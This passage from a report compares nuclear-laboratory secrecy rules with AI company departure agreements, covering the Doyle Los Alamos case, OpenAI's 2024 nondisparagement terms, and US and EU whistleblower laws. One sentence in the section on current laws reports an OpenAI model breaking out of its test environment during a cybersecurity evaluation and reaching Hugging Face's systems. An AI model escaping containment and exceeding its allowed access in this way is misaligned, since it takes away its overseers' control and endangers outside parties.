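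DOE's Office of Classification and the State Department agreed that the article contained classified information. In September 2013 David Clark, who ran a research center at Los Alamos, completed an internal review. He concluded that Doyle had followed the rules and that the people who considered the article classified had also acted in good faith, and he found no evidence of interference with intellectual freedom. He criticized the laboratory's unclear policy on private writing and its poor training, and called the situation "unacceptable" for employees.

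Doyle filed a retaliation complaint under the Department of Energy's Contractor Employee Protection Program that November. NNSA dismissed it, partly because Doyle had disclosed classified information. In its decision *In the matter of James E. Doyle* (2014), the department's Office of Hearings and Appeals rejected that reason because the disclosure was in the article, not in a whistleblower report. But it upheld the complaint's dismissal on June 24, 2014, holding that a "debatable assertion" that an official had misapplied guidance did not reveal a "substantial violation" of law.

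Two weeks later, on July 8, the laboratory laid Doyle off. The Center for Public Integrity had asked NNSA about his case the day before.

Doyle appealed to the Secretary of Energy. His lawyer relied on two parts of the executive order (Mark S. Zaid, P.C., *In the matter of James E. Doyle*, 2014). One forbids officials to classify information to prevent embarrassment, and the other restricts reclassification after an authorized declassification and release. The second argument was probably weaker, because a reviewer who clears a secret by mistake has not declassified it. The deputy secretary rejected the appeal in September, according to the Center for Public Integrity (2014), but the head of NNSA, Frank Klotz, asked DOE's inspector general to investigate whether the article had led to Doyle's layoff.

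Doyle's second complaint, about the layoff, got further. NNSA accepted it in November 2014, and mediation began in January (Jacobson 2015, *NNSA Accepts Second Whistleblower Claim From Laid-Off Los Alamos Analyst*). The laboratory had offered Doyle three and a half months' severance pay, but he wanted 18 to 24 months. In August 2015 the contractor asked DOE to dismiss the complaint. In *Doyle Whistleblower Case*, a letter to the secretary, Doyle (2015) protested that the inspector general had still not carried out the promised investigation.

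The outcome of the complaint is not publicly clear. *Whistleblower Cases*, from the Department of Energy's Office of Hearings and Appeals, lists decisions from December 31, 2015 to the end of 2020, and none is in Doyle's name. The parties may have settled, or DOE may have closed the case in late 2015.

### Security judgment or punishment

Los Alamos attributed the layoff to "unavailable funding" and called the loss of intelligence access routine, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Letter to the Department of Energy Regarding Termination of Dr. James Doyle* (2014), which criticized both explanations. Scott Gibbs, a senior manager at the time, told the Center for Public Integrity that a weapons scientist at the laboratory first raised the possibility of classified information. House Armed Services Committee staff then raised the same concern. Gibbs disagreed with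 Doyle's views but said that, to his knowledge, the committee's staff had not complained about them. Doyle's former supervisor, Richard Wallace, respected his work but said funding for his kind of expertise had been hard to find.

Even if the article contained a secret, the laboratory may have punished Doyle for his opinion. DOE's first ruling dealt mostly with the classification dispute and did not address the laboratory's motive. Several kinds of evidence are relevant to that motive.

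*What reviewers ask the author to change.* A security reviewer should object to particular facts, whatever conclusion the author draws from them. Doyle said one manager told him in 2010 that future reviews would cover "message and political content." He said another manager, who saw a draft of the 2013 article, told him to balance it with pro-nuclear arguments. If his account is right, those managers were objecting to his opinions. Wallace attended the second conversation and recalled no classification concerns, but he said the managers would not have asked the laboratory to stop publication.

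*How reviewers treat other authors.* Doyle wrote that in April 2013 Gerth cleared an article by a member of the contractor's board that contained the same information. If the passages matched, this would be strong evidence of bias, but it could also reflect confusion, because the reviewers lacked clear guidance on the subject.

The laboratory never asked *Survival* to withdraw the article. That is weak evidence about whether officials thought it dangerous, because a request would have drawn attention to any secret it contained and helped to confirm it.

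One test of a penalty is whether it fits the security problem. A finding that a draft was classified, even a mistaken one, is a reason to purge the home computer that held it, but not to lay off its author 17 months later. Nuclear Watch New Mexico, an advocacy group that supported Doyle, reported in *Los Alamos National Laboratory Files Motion to Dismiss James Doyle Whistleblower Case* that the laboratory laid off only 14 of its more than 10,000 employees that year. Zaid added that Doyle was the only one laid off in his group of 50, and put the odds of that at 2 percent. That figure assumes the laboratory chose at random, but an analyst in a poorly funded field would have been more likely to be chosen.

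The classification is easier to defend than the layoff. Two offices outside the laboratory agreed with it, although both were applying government policy and neither was asked why the laboratory had reopened the review. The timing of the layoff still looks suspicious, and there is no public sign that anyone independent tested the laboratory's explanation.

An author in a similar position should keep her clearance notice and, through secure channels, give reviewers any published examples of the same information. She should challenge the classification separately from any complaint about punishment, because she can lose the classification challenge and still have a good case about the punishment. She should also consider section 4712, which does not require a violation of law to be "substantial." Doyle's first complaint failed on that requirement.

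### Six documents that Los Alamos failed to protect

Los Alamos was also making the opposite error. *Allegations Concerning Information Protection at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (Department of Energy Office of Inspector General, February 2015) identified six documents that the laboratory had wrongly treated as unclassified. A draft of the report had already appeared on a blog by January, when Jacobson (2015) described it in *Draft DOE IG Report Raises Problems With LANL Classification Officer*.

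Four of the errors arose because the chief classification officer had not distributed a new classification bulletin promptly or explained how to apply it. One involved an article, apparently Doyle's, that the officer classified after two analysts had cleared it, one before publication and one after. In another, a manager who had never received the bulletin approved a presentation, and an employee unknowingly revealed classified information at a large public event. The officer said he had asked an analyst to distribute the bulletin, but the analysts denied it. He issued guidance on applying the bulletin almost two years late.

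The officer made the other two errors himself. He used an unclassified system to write a paper on a classified subject and sent it, encrypted, to a colleague at Sandia. He also approved a research proposal that another agency later found to be classified. The wrongly marked version stayed in the laboratory's unclassified library for six months after he classified the proposal.

The inspector general's findings in the Doyle case partly support each side's account. The inspector general treated the late classification as correct but blamed the laboratory for the earlier clearance. The findings also include an analyst's complaint that the officer had not explained why he classified one article but not others on the same subject. Doyle told investigators that his article had been overclassified. A spokeswoman for the inspector general later said that the inquiry had not examined whether overclassification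 was a problem.

Senior managers had dismissed the classification staff's complaints as coming from disgruntled employees. The federal official who oversaw the program said nobody had told him about the errors, although he already had evidence of similar problems from a DOE evaluation. NNSA accepted the inspector general's recommendations to improve oversight, distribute guidance on time and look for other errors. Gerth, who had retired in May 2014, called the report "technically inaccurate" but did not elaborate.

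## AI company agreements exposed in 2024 and what replaced them

Until May 2024, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, told departing employees that they could lose shares they already owned if they refused to promise never to criticize the company. Los Alamos could lay James Doyle off, but it never claimed that it could take back pay he had already earned.

### What OpenAI's departure papers required

Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed the terms on May 17, 2024. According to her report, as quoted by Willison (2024), the agreement barred former employees from criticizing OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and even admitting that it existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. The secrecy term helps explain why outsiders learned of the agreement so late.

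Piper's second report, on May 22, drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. Vox published a separation letter under which departing staff had to sign a release of claims (a promise not to sue) within 60 days to keep their vested units. In two cases, the papers expired after seven days. A company representative refused one employee's request for another week to review them, and a second employee who wanted two more weeks was warned that not signing "could impact your equity."

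One former employee hired a lawyer and still declined to sign. OpenAI then changed its threat, telling him in new papers that he would be shut out of future tender offers, the occasional sales a private company arranges so staff can turn their shares into cash. He would keep his equity but might be unable to sell it for years.

The incorporation documents of the holding company that managed the equity also let OpenAI reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero at its "sole and absolute discretion" and decide who took part in tender offers.

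A court might not have enforced the nondisparagement clause. A contract normally requires each side to give something, and the agreement Piper described gave employees only equity they had already earned. OpenAI could have replied that its incorporation documents had always made the equity conditional on signing a release. Few people would risk their savings to test the clause in court, especially with a week to decide.

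### What refusing could cost

Pay at Anthropic, a competitor that makes the Claude models, gives an idea of the sums involved. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, cite self-reported figures that put median pay for its engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. Suppose an engineer on that pay stays for four years, all of her equity vests, and its price does not change. She would hold between:

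- $557,000 × 0.44 × 4 = about $980,000
- $557,000 × 0.57 × 4 = about $1.27 million

Her cash pay over the same four years would be about $960,000 to $1.25 million. So if she refused to sign an agreement like OpenAI's, she could lose roughly as much as the company had paid her in cash. If the price had tripled while she worked there, she could lose $2.9 million to $3.8 million.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, faced this choice with nearly $2 million in vested equity at stake, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). He refused to sign, though he could not have known that OpenAI would back down after the press coverage.

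### The apology and the releases

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized the day after the first report. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, that the provision should not have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

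Kwon had signed the separation letter with the 60-day deadline, and Altman had signed the incorporation documents in April 2023. Their signatures do not prove that either man read every clause, but these clauses were unusual. One employment lawyer told Vox that threatening vested equity was "egregious and unusual." Fortune (2025) reported that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, later accused Altman in a court declaration of lying to employees about how much he had known. The declaration supported Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and Markov by then worked for Anthropic, so it is not neutral evidence.

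OpenAI messaged former employees on May 23, promising not to cancel their vested units whether or not they had signed. It also said it would remove nondisparagement clauses from its standard departure papers and release former staff from existing ones, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual." In a mutual clause, the company also promises not to criticize the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described the releases as covering a majority of past employees, so some probably remained bound, likely senior people who had the bargaining power to negotiate a promise in return.

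OpenAI also said it would not enforce nonsolicitation clauses, which typically stop former staff from recruiting their old colleagues. Former staff still had to keep the company's confidential information secret, so a researcher could call the company reckless but might not be able to describe the test results that made her think so. The message was also weaker than a signed amendment, although a company would have trouble suing someone who had relied on it when speaking out.

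OpenAI was vaguer about tender offers. It told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it did not expect this to change. That did not rule out excluding someone for criticizing the company.

### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

In June 2024, one or more anonymous whistleblowers complained about OpenAI's agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. The public learned of the complaint in July, when The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* reported on a follow-up letter from the whistleblowers' lawyers to the commission's chair. The Post obtained the letter from Senator Charles Grassley's office.

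The lawyers alleged four violations, which Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024) lists. Each resembles something the SEC had already punished elsewhere:

- *No exemption for regulators.* The nondisparagement clauses made no exception for telling the SEC about securities violations. In 2023 the SEC had fined D.E. Shaw, an investment firm, $10 million over a confidentiality rule with a similar gap.
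- *Consent before contacting regulators.* Staff needed the company's permission to give confidential information to federal authorities. KBR's interview statement had contained a similar requirement.
- *Secrecy about the agreements.* Staff had to keep quiet about agreements that, the lawyers argued, themselves violated securities rules. J.P. Morgan had paid $18 million in January 2024 over agreements that made clients keep their settlements confidential.
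- *Waiver of awards.* The SEC pays successful whistleblowers a share of the penalties it collects, and OpenAI's staff had to give up that money. Monolith Resources, a Nebraska energy and technology company, had paid $225,000 over a similar waiver.

The lawyers wanted OpenAI fined even if it had already corrected its documents. They also asked the SEC to require companies to tell current and former staff that improper agreements were void.

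OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that the company had already removed nondisparagement terms from its departure process. Her statement, quoted in Legal Dive, a publication for company lawyers, does not directly address the allegations about consent and awards. A policy that protects disclosures is also little use to an employee whose contract contradicts it, because she cannot easily tell which one the company will follow.

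The complaint's outcome is not public. The whistleblowers' lawyer, Stephen Kohn, told the Post that the SEC had responded, but the commission does not confirm whether it has received a particular complaint. There is no public sign that it has penalized OpenAI over these agreements. The SEC can close an inquiry without announcing anything, so this does not mean it found the agreements lawful.

### How Rule 21F-17 works

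The main rule in the complaint was Rule 21F-17, which the SEC adopted under the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law. The rule took effect on August 12, 2011. Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC* (2015) quotes its central sentence: "No person may take any action to impede an individual" from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation. Enforcing a confidentiality agreement to prevent such communication, or threatening to enforce one, counts as impeding.

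In 2015, the SEC penalized a company for the wording of an agreement for the first time, in a case against KBR (SEC, 2015). It later brought cases against seven public companies, again without evidence that the wording had silenced anyone, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from the SEC’s Latest Enforcement Sweep*. A company therefore cannot defend a clause by showing that it never enforced it, which was much of Altman's defense of OpenAI.

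The SEC has continued to enforce the rule under the current administration. *In re Foot Locker* (2026) concerned separation agreements that about 148 employees of the shoe retailer signed between July 2020 and June 2024. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), another law firm, takes the case as evidence that the SEC will still bring such cases under its chair, Paul Atkins.

The rule also covers privately held companies, such as OpenAI in 2024. Its text applies to any "person," which in securities law includes companies. Private companies sell securities to investors, and often to their own staff, and can defraud the buyers. When the SEC (2023) announced the Monolith case, its regional director warned both private and public companies. Monolith settled without admitting or denying the findings. Companies usually do so in these cases, so courts have had little opportunity to decide how far the rule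 extends.

A more serious limit for AI staff is that the rule protects only reports to the SEC about securities violations, and a dangerous AI model is not in itself a securities violation. Suppose an engineer believes that her company skipped a test for whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon. She can report a possible fraud if the company told investors that it had run the test, but if it told them nothing, she may have nothing to report to the SEC.

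Rule 21F-17 also would not have prevented OpenAI's best-known term, a lifelong ban on criticizing the company in public. Such a ban could comply with the rule if it made clear that staff could still go to the SEC and keep any award.

### What OpenAI told Congress

Members of Congress wrote to Altman at least three times that summer. In a July 22 letter, Senator Brian Schatz and four colleagues asked him to confirm that OpenAI would not enforce permanent nondisparagement agreements (U.S. Senate, 2024). They also asked whether the company would give up other ways of penalizing critics, such as excluding them from tender offers.

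Kwon answered on July 31. NDTV reported that he promised OpenAI would not enforce nondisparagement agreements, except mutual ones, against current or former employees. On tender offers, he repeated that the company would not cancel vested equity, which did not answer the senators' question. OpenAI had told staff internally that former employees could take part in future sales, but he did not tell the senators this, which gave people with unsold shares some reason to worry.

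Grassley (2024) wrote the next day, after his staff had spoken to OpenAI's staff twice. He asked for copies of any revised agreements and details of any SEC investigations of the company since 2023. He also asked how many employees had requested permission to disclose information to federal authorities since 2023, and whether OpenAI had allowed it. The question about permission was a good way to test the allegation about consent, because the company would have records of any requests, and a lack of requests might mean the requirement had discouraged people from asking. Grassley wanted answers by August 15, but no reply from OpenAI appears to be public.

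Warren and Trahan, two Democrats in Congress, also wrote to Altman about the nondisparagement clauses. According to the law firm Orrick (2024), they asked for OpenAI's employee handbook and information about its "Integrity Line," a telephone line for staff concerns, among other things, by August 22. They were right to ask for the handbook, because a company can correct its contracts and still discourage reports through its internal rules.

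### The "right to warn" letter

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence." They argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems but have only weak obligations to share it with governments, and financial reasons not to. They said employees were therefore among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies.

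They also argued that ordinary whistleblower law could not solve this problem, because it mostly protects people who report lawbreaking, and many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal. An engineer who believes her employer is about to release a dangerous model may not be able to name a law that forbids it.

The signers asked companies to commit to four principles:

- no agreements that prohibit criticism over risk-related concerns, and no retaliation by withholding vested economic benefits
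- an anonymous way to raise such concerns with the company's board, regulators and a suitable independent organization
- a culture in which staff may criticize the company openly, as long as they protect trade secrets
- no retaliation against staff who go public with risk-related confidential information after other channels have failed

The last is the hardest for a company to accept. An employee could disclose real secrets because of a mistaken fear, and a company cannot retrieve a secret once a newspaper has printed it. The signers tried to meet this objection by accepting that staff should use an adequate anonymous channel if one exists, and should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. But in an emergency, the employee would still be the one deciding whether the channel was adequate.

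Their public allegations were not very specific. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* notes that Kokotajlo's only concrete complaint in the accompanying press coverage was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it at the time. The lack of detail could mean that the signers had little to reveal, or that their agreements kept them from revealing more. One drawback of such broad agreements is that outsiders cannot tell which.

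The signers' legal argument was largely correct for private companies, but federal employees and the staff of federal contractors already had protection for reporting dangers even when no law had been broken. A Los Alamos physicist who reported an unregulated hazard to an inspector general therefore had more protection than an OpenAI researcher who reported one to a federal agency.

### What the companies changed

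Anthropic had also used nondisparagement clauses in some severance agreements, as Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, acknowledged on the web forum LessWrong in July 2024. He wrote that the company had begun removing them from its standard agreements in June, that people who had signed one were free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the clauses against anyone who raised safety concerns. An important difference from OpenAI's terms was that severance pay is new money, so an employee could turn it down without losing anything she already owned.

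In October 2024 Anthropic added a similar commitment to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes how it manages dangerous capabilities. Any nondisparagement clause it offered would leave people free to raise safety concerns publicly and to reveal that the clause existed. This commitment is narrower than OpenAI's promise because it would still allow a clause against criticism unrelated to safety, but broader because it has no exception for mutual agreements.

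Google DeepMind does not appear to have announced a comparable change, although one current and one former employee signed the open letter. Because Google's parent company, Alphabet, is publicly traded, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects DeepMind's American staff if they report suspected fraud against shareholders, even if only to a supervisor. OpenAI's staff lacked this protection in 2024.

OpenAI published its full whistleblowing policy, the Raising Concerns Policy, in October 2024. It offers staff an anonymous hotline, forbids retaliation and recognizes their right to report to government agencies. Many companies keep such policies internal. In July 2026, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, was still campaigning for them to publish theirs.

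Publishing a policy lets job applicants and lawyers check its terms. But a company can usually change its policy without anyone else's consent, so someone leaving an AI company should ask for the exception to be written into the separation agreement.

A good policy also cannot show why a particular person was fired. OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024, after he had written a memo criticizing its security. By his account, discussed in Zvi's *OpenAI #8*, the company told him that the memo was the reason he was fired instead of warned. OpenAI has denied that it fired him for raising concerns. Sayidali and colleagues describe a second case, in which OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for discriminating against a male colleague on the basis of sex, which she denies. Neither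 dispute was about a nondisclosure agreement, so better contract terms would not have resolved either one.

### Laws that now apply, or might

Several laws and bills now deal with reports from AI company staff. At most, they stop a company from using the part of an agreement that conflicts with a protected report, and none cancels the whole agreement.

| Rule | Reports it covers | Effect on a conflicting agreement | Status in December 2026 |
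|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 21F-17 | Possible securities violations, reported to the SEC | The company may not use or enforce it to impede a report | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risks and violations of SB 53, reported by certain safety staff | The developer may not make or enforce it | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Lawbreaking, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | No express rule | In force |
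| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Violations of federal law involving AI, or a substantial and specific danger | The company cannot enforce it against a protected report | Bill, not passed |
| EU whistleblower directive | Breaches of the EU's AI Act, among other laws | Staff cannot sign away their rights | Covers the AI Act since August 2, 2026 |

Sayidali and colleagues describe a recent incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation, exploited a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The differences between these agreements would matter greatly to an employee who had seen the danger beforehand and wanted to warn a government agency.

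In California, SB 53 would protect an engineer who reported a flaw, but only if her job involved assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed the same flaw would not qualify. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed who was eligible.

She would also need reasonable cause to believe that the danger came from a "catastrophic" risk, which the law defines as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A break-in at one company might well fall below that threshold. SB 53 also protects reports that a developer has violated the act, for example by not following the safety framework that the act requires large developers to publish, although Sayidali and colleagues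 treat the catastrophic-risk threshold as the limit of the law's protection. If OpenAI's framework committed the company to secure test environments, she could report a breach of that commitment even if the risk was not catastrophic.

California's SB 53 protects employees on an AI developer's safety team when they report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager with power over them or the problem they report, but not when they report to a journalist. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Employees outside the safety team have to rely on section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, which protects nearly all employees in the state but only when they report suspected lawbreaking.

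New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Legislators removed whistleblower protections from an early draft, so staff there must rely on section 740 of the Labor Law. For many of them, section 740 is better than SB 53 because it covers former employees and many independent contractors as well as current staff in any job, and it does not require the danger to be catastrophic. The employee with the warning would still have to show a danger to public health or safety, which is easier if the model might reach a hospital than a software company. She would usually have to make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before going to a government body.

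The RAISE Act will still help staff indirectly. Once it is in force, section 740 will protect reports of violations of the Act, because it already protects reports of violations of law.

### The federal bill

Grassley and five other senators from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) in May 2025, and it was referred to the Senate committee on health, education, labor and pensions. The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report to a regulator, the attorney general, a member of Congress, or a supervisor with authority to act.

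The bill would fit the Hugging Face case better than the state laws, because it covers dangers to national security as well as to public health and safety. But it protects a report of a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, and Gitau and colleagues warn that an employee might therefore have to prove both that the danger was real and that the response was inadequate. The employer could cite almost any response as a defense. They recommend deleting the phrase, which has no precedent in federal whistleblower law.

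Gitau and colleagues also think the bill addresses restrictive agreements too late. An employer could not enforce one against someone who had made a protected report, but could still have everyone sign it. They want Congress to copy the approach of Rule 21F-17, which prohibits the agreement itself from impeding reports. They are right that this would also help employees whom an agreement deters from reporting at all.

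The remedy may also be too small. The bill offers double back pay but does not mention equity, and courts disagree about whether unvested shares count. If a company fired the engineer who earns $557,000 in cash and equity, and she was out of work for a year, double back pay would be about $480,000 to $620,000 based on cash alone, or about $1.1 million with equity included.

The bill also does not cover reports that a company broke a state law such as SB 53. It leaves out researchers at independent organizations that test a company's models, because the company does not employ them. Like the American laws above, it does not protect disclosures to the press.

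Office of Senator Chuck Grassley's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* announced that 22 groups had endorsed the bill. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, where they had a better chance of a vote. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a broader draft from the same month, also contains a section against retaliation. Policy Soup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a page that tracks legislation, shows the original bill still in committee, and none of these proposals appears to have become law.

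The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, so Grassley will be in the minority when the new Congress meets. Since three of the bill's six original sponsors were Democrats, someone could readily reintroduce it.

Congress is also considering three larger bills on the most advanced AI systems. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that none of them would override stronger state laws, so staff in California and New York would probably keep their protections if one passed.

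### The European Union

The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most capable general-purpose models, opened a whistleblower channel in November 2025. Gitau and colleagues call it the first in the world designed for AI. Insiders can use it to report suspected breaches of the AI Act, and can do so anonymously.

Legal protection came later, when the EU's whistleblower directive began covering reports of AI Act breaches on August 2, 2026. The directive protects employees, contractors, shareholders and job applicants, who cannot waive these rights by contract. They are not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement if they had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach.

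The directive also protects some public disclosures, which no American rule in the table does. An employee can go to the press if she has reported to the authorities and they have not acted in time, or if she has reasonable grounds to believe there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public. This is close to what the "right to warn" signers requested, except that the report must still concern a breach of law. That condition is easier to meet in Europe because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. An employee who thinks her company has ignored such a risk can usually describe it as a breach.

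An OpenAI researcher in San Francisco can send information to the AI Office, but the directive may not protect her job. Each member state enforces it through its own law, and those laws may not cover an American employee fired by an American company in California. Her practical protection would still come from SB 53, if she works on safety, or from section 1102.5, if she can identify a law that her employer has broken.

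## Comparing laboratory and AI company rules clause by clause

The table compares four documents: SF 312, the confidentiality terms a laboratory contractor typically sets for new staff, the departure papers OpenAI used until May 2024, and the January 2026 version of OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, which applies to employees, interns and outside workers (OpenAI, 2026). Contractors' agreements vary, so the contractor column gives common terms and legal limits. The OpenAI policy mainly covers how staff may report problems, and their duty to keep company secrets comes from separate agreements.

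| | SF 312 | Contractor's agreement | OpenAI's old departure papers | OpenAI's current policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information covered | Classified, or awaiting a classification decision | Business information, inventions, partners' data | Confidential information, and the agreement itself | Confidential information, which it does not define |
| Criticism | Allowed if it reveals nothing classified | Hiring terms rarely address it, but a severance agreement may ban it | Banned | No ban, but leaking to the media is misconduct |
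| Duration | Until the government releases the signer in writing | Varies, with a limit of five years for some joint research | Life, for the ban on criticism | Until OpenAI changes the policy |
| Penalty | Loss of clearance, court orders, loss of royalties, and prison under separate statutes | Discipline, dismissal or a lawsuit | Loss of vested equity or of the chance to sell it | Discipline |
| Whistleblower wording | The full anti-gag statement | No set wording, but no limits on reporting fraud, waste or abuse to federal investigators | No exception for the SEC, according to the whistleblowers' complaint | A right to report to outside authorities without telling OpenAI |
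| Lawful recipients | Authorized people for classified information, anyone for the rest | Federal investigators, and the others listed in section 4712 | Federal authorities only with OpenAI's consent, according to the complaint | Any government body authorized to receive the report |
| Review of a secrecy decision | The agency, then an interagency panel, but only DOE for Restricted Data | The contractor, or a court if someone sues | OpenAI, or a court if someone sues | No procedure |
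| Audit | Inspectors general | DOE's contracting officer or inspector general, though neither has to read it | No regular auditor | No regular outside auditor |

### Scope, duration and penalties

SF 312 covers the narrowest range of information, and a signer who is unsure whether a fact is classified can ask an official. An AI company decides for itself what is confidential. OpenAI also treats taking documents outside its IT system as theft "unless protected by law", so an employee who copies a file as evidence has to know which laws would protect her.

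SF 312 and OpenAI's old ban on criticism could both bind a signer for life, but the information SF 312 protects is often declassified eventually. Executive Order 13526 automatically declassifies most historically valuable records after 25 years, with exemptions, although Restricted Data has no such deadline. The ban on criticizing OpenAI would have ended only if the company released the signer.

Only SF 312 warns signers about prison. Section 793, one of the statutes it cites, carries a sentence of up to ten years. Breaking a company agreement is not a crime in itself, but stealing trade secrets is, so an engineer who takes a model's code to a competitor also risks up to ten years in prison, in addition to a lawsuit.

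OpenAI's old financial penalty was unrelated to the harm done. Under SF 312, the government can claim only what a signer earns from the disclosure, whereas OpenAI could cancel shares worth years of pay over a remark that revealed no confidential information.

### Reporting and oversight

OpenAI's current wording on outside reports is easier to use than the anti-gag statement in paragraph 10 of SF 312. OpenAI tells staff that they are "always free to report concerns to an outside authority" and gives examples, including the SEC, Congress and the California attorney general. Paragraph 10 mostly refers signers to other laws, which they have to look up.

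But those laws bind the government, whereas OpenAI's promise may not be enforceable. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the policy has no binding language that adds to statutory protection. Most American technology companies also reserve the right to dismiss staff at will.

The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and others lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that the protections could expose trade secrets. However, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) notes that Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025.

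An employee's protection also depends on whom she reports to. OpenAI encourages staff to report internally first, but the Supreme Court has ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act's ban on retaliation does not cover people who report internally but not to the SEC. AIWI therefore recommends seeing an independent lawyer before raising a serious concern. Employees of laboratory contractors are better protected, because section 4712 covers some internal reports.

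OpenAI's Compliance team reviews AI safety concerns with subject experts and can pass them to senior leaders or a committee of the board. The team aims to check that the right people made the relevant decision with enough information. This process could help an engineer who thinks a model is unsafe to release, but not one who thinks the company should publish her test results.

No outside auditor has the access to OpenAI's agreements that inspectors general have to federal ones. AIWI assessed the text of OpenAI's policy and judged that the company had at least partly adopted 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations. It found no commitment to the monthly updates for whistleblowers or the quarterly reports to directors that SB 53 requires, though OpenAI may provide both without mentioning them in the policy.

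Other companies are harder to assess. Meta and xAI had no public whistleblowing policy in November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). In January 2026, AIWI still listed both as having none, along with Google DeepMind. By then, Anthropic had released a narrower policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

### Which rules are stricter

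Suppose a physicist left Lawrence Livermore in 2023, a researcher left OpenAI after signing its exit paperwork, and each wrote a newspaper article about her former employer.

If the articles said only that managers cared more about speed than safety, the physicist would not have violated SF 312, but the researcher could have lost her shares. If each article revealed a secret design, the physicist could have gone to prison, while the researcher would more likely have faced a lawsuit and the loss of her shares. If the physicist had also signed Form 4414, she might have had to submit even a harmless article for review, depending on its subject.

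The laboratory rules are harsher than OpenAI's old terms on people who reveal secrets, but more lenient on people who express opinions. The laboratories' strictness is easier to defend because nobody can take back a published weapon design, and Congress has at least required an exception for whistleblowers. Defamation law already covers a company's fair interest in stopping false attacks on its reputation.

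OpenAI's current terms on criticism are much closer to the laboratories'. The main remaining difference is that OpenAI employees have fewer ways to get anyone outside the company to enforce their rights.

### Publication controls

Laboratories publish much of their review procedure, so an author can find out who will read her paper and on what grounds they can refuse it. OpenAI's policy forbids unauthorized disclosure but does not explain how a researcher gets authorization. A private company may hold back a paper because it would help a competitor or make the company look bad, whereas federal officials may not classify information to avoid embarrassment.

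Some of the clearest recent examples of AI companies publishing or withholding research come from cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and another on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use. By December, Anthropic and OpenAI were withholding their methods for attacking cryptography that protects the internet. Publishing the earlier attacks is consistent with withholding the later methods, because the later findings could help attackers before everyone has switched to safer cryptography.

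OpenAI has also restricted what its staff may work on. The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reported that Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, told researchers to stop using its AI on problems that might break cryptography. *OpenAI Bans Crypto-Breaking Math Research, Warning a Breakthrough Could 'Melt the Internet'* (Faisal, 2026) reported that any such work was to stay "need-to-know". OpenAI declined to comment.

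Chen's instruction goes further than a laboratory's publication review, because a researcher who follows it may have nothing to publish. A physicist whose paper Los Alamos refuses to release can normally continue the research and share it with cleared colleagues.

### The December 2026 dispute over cryptography

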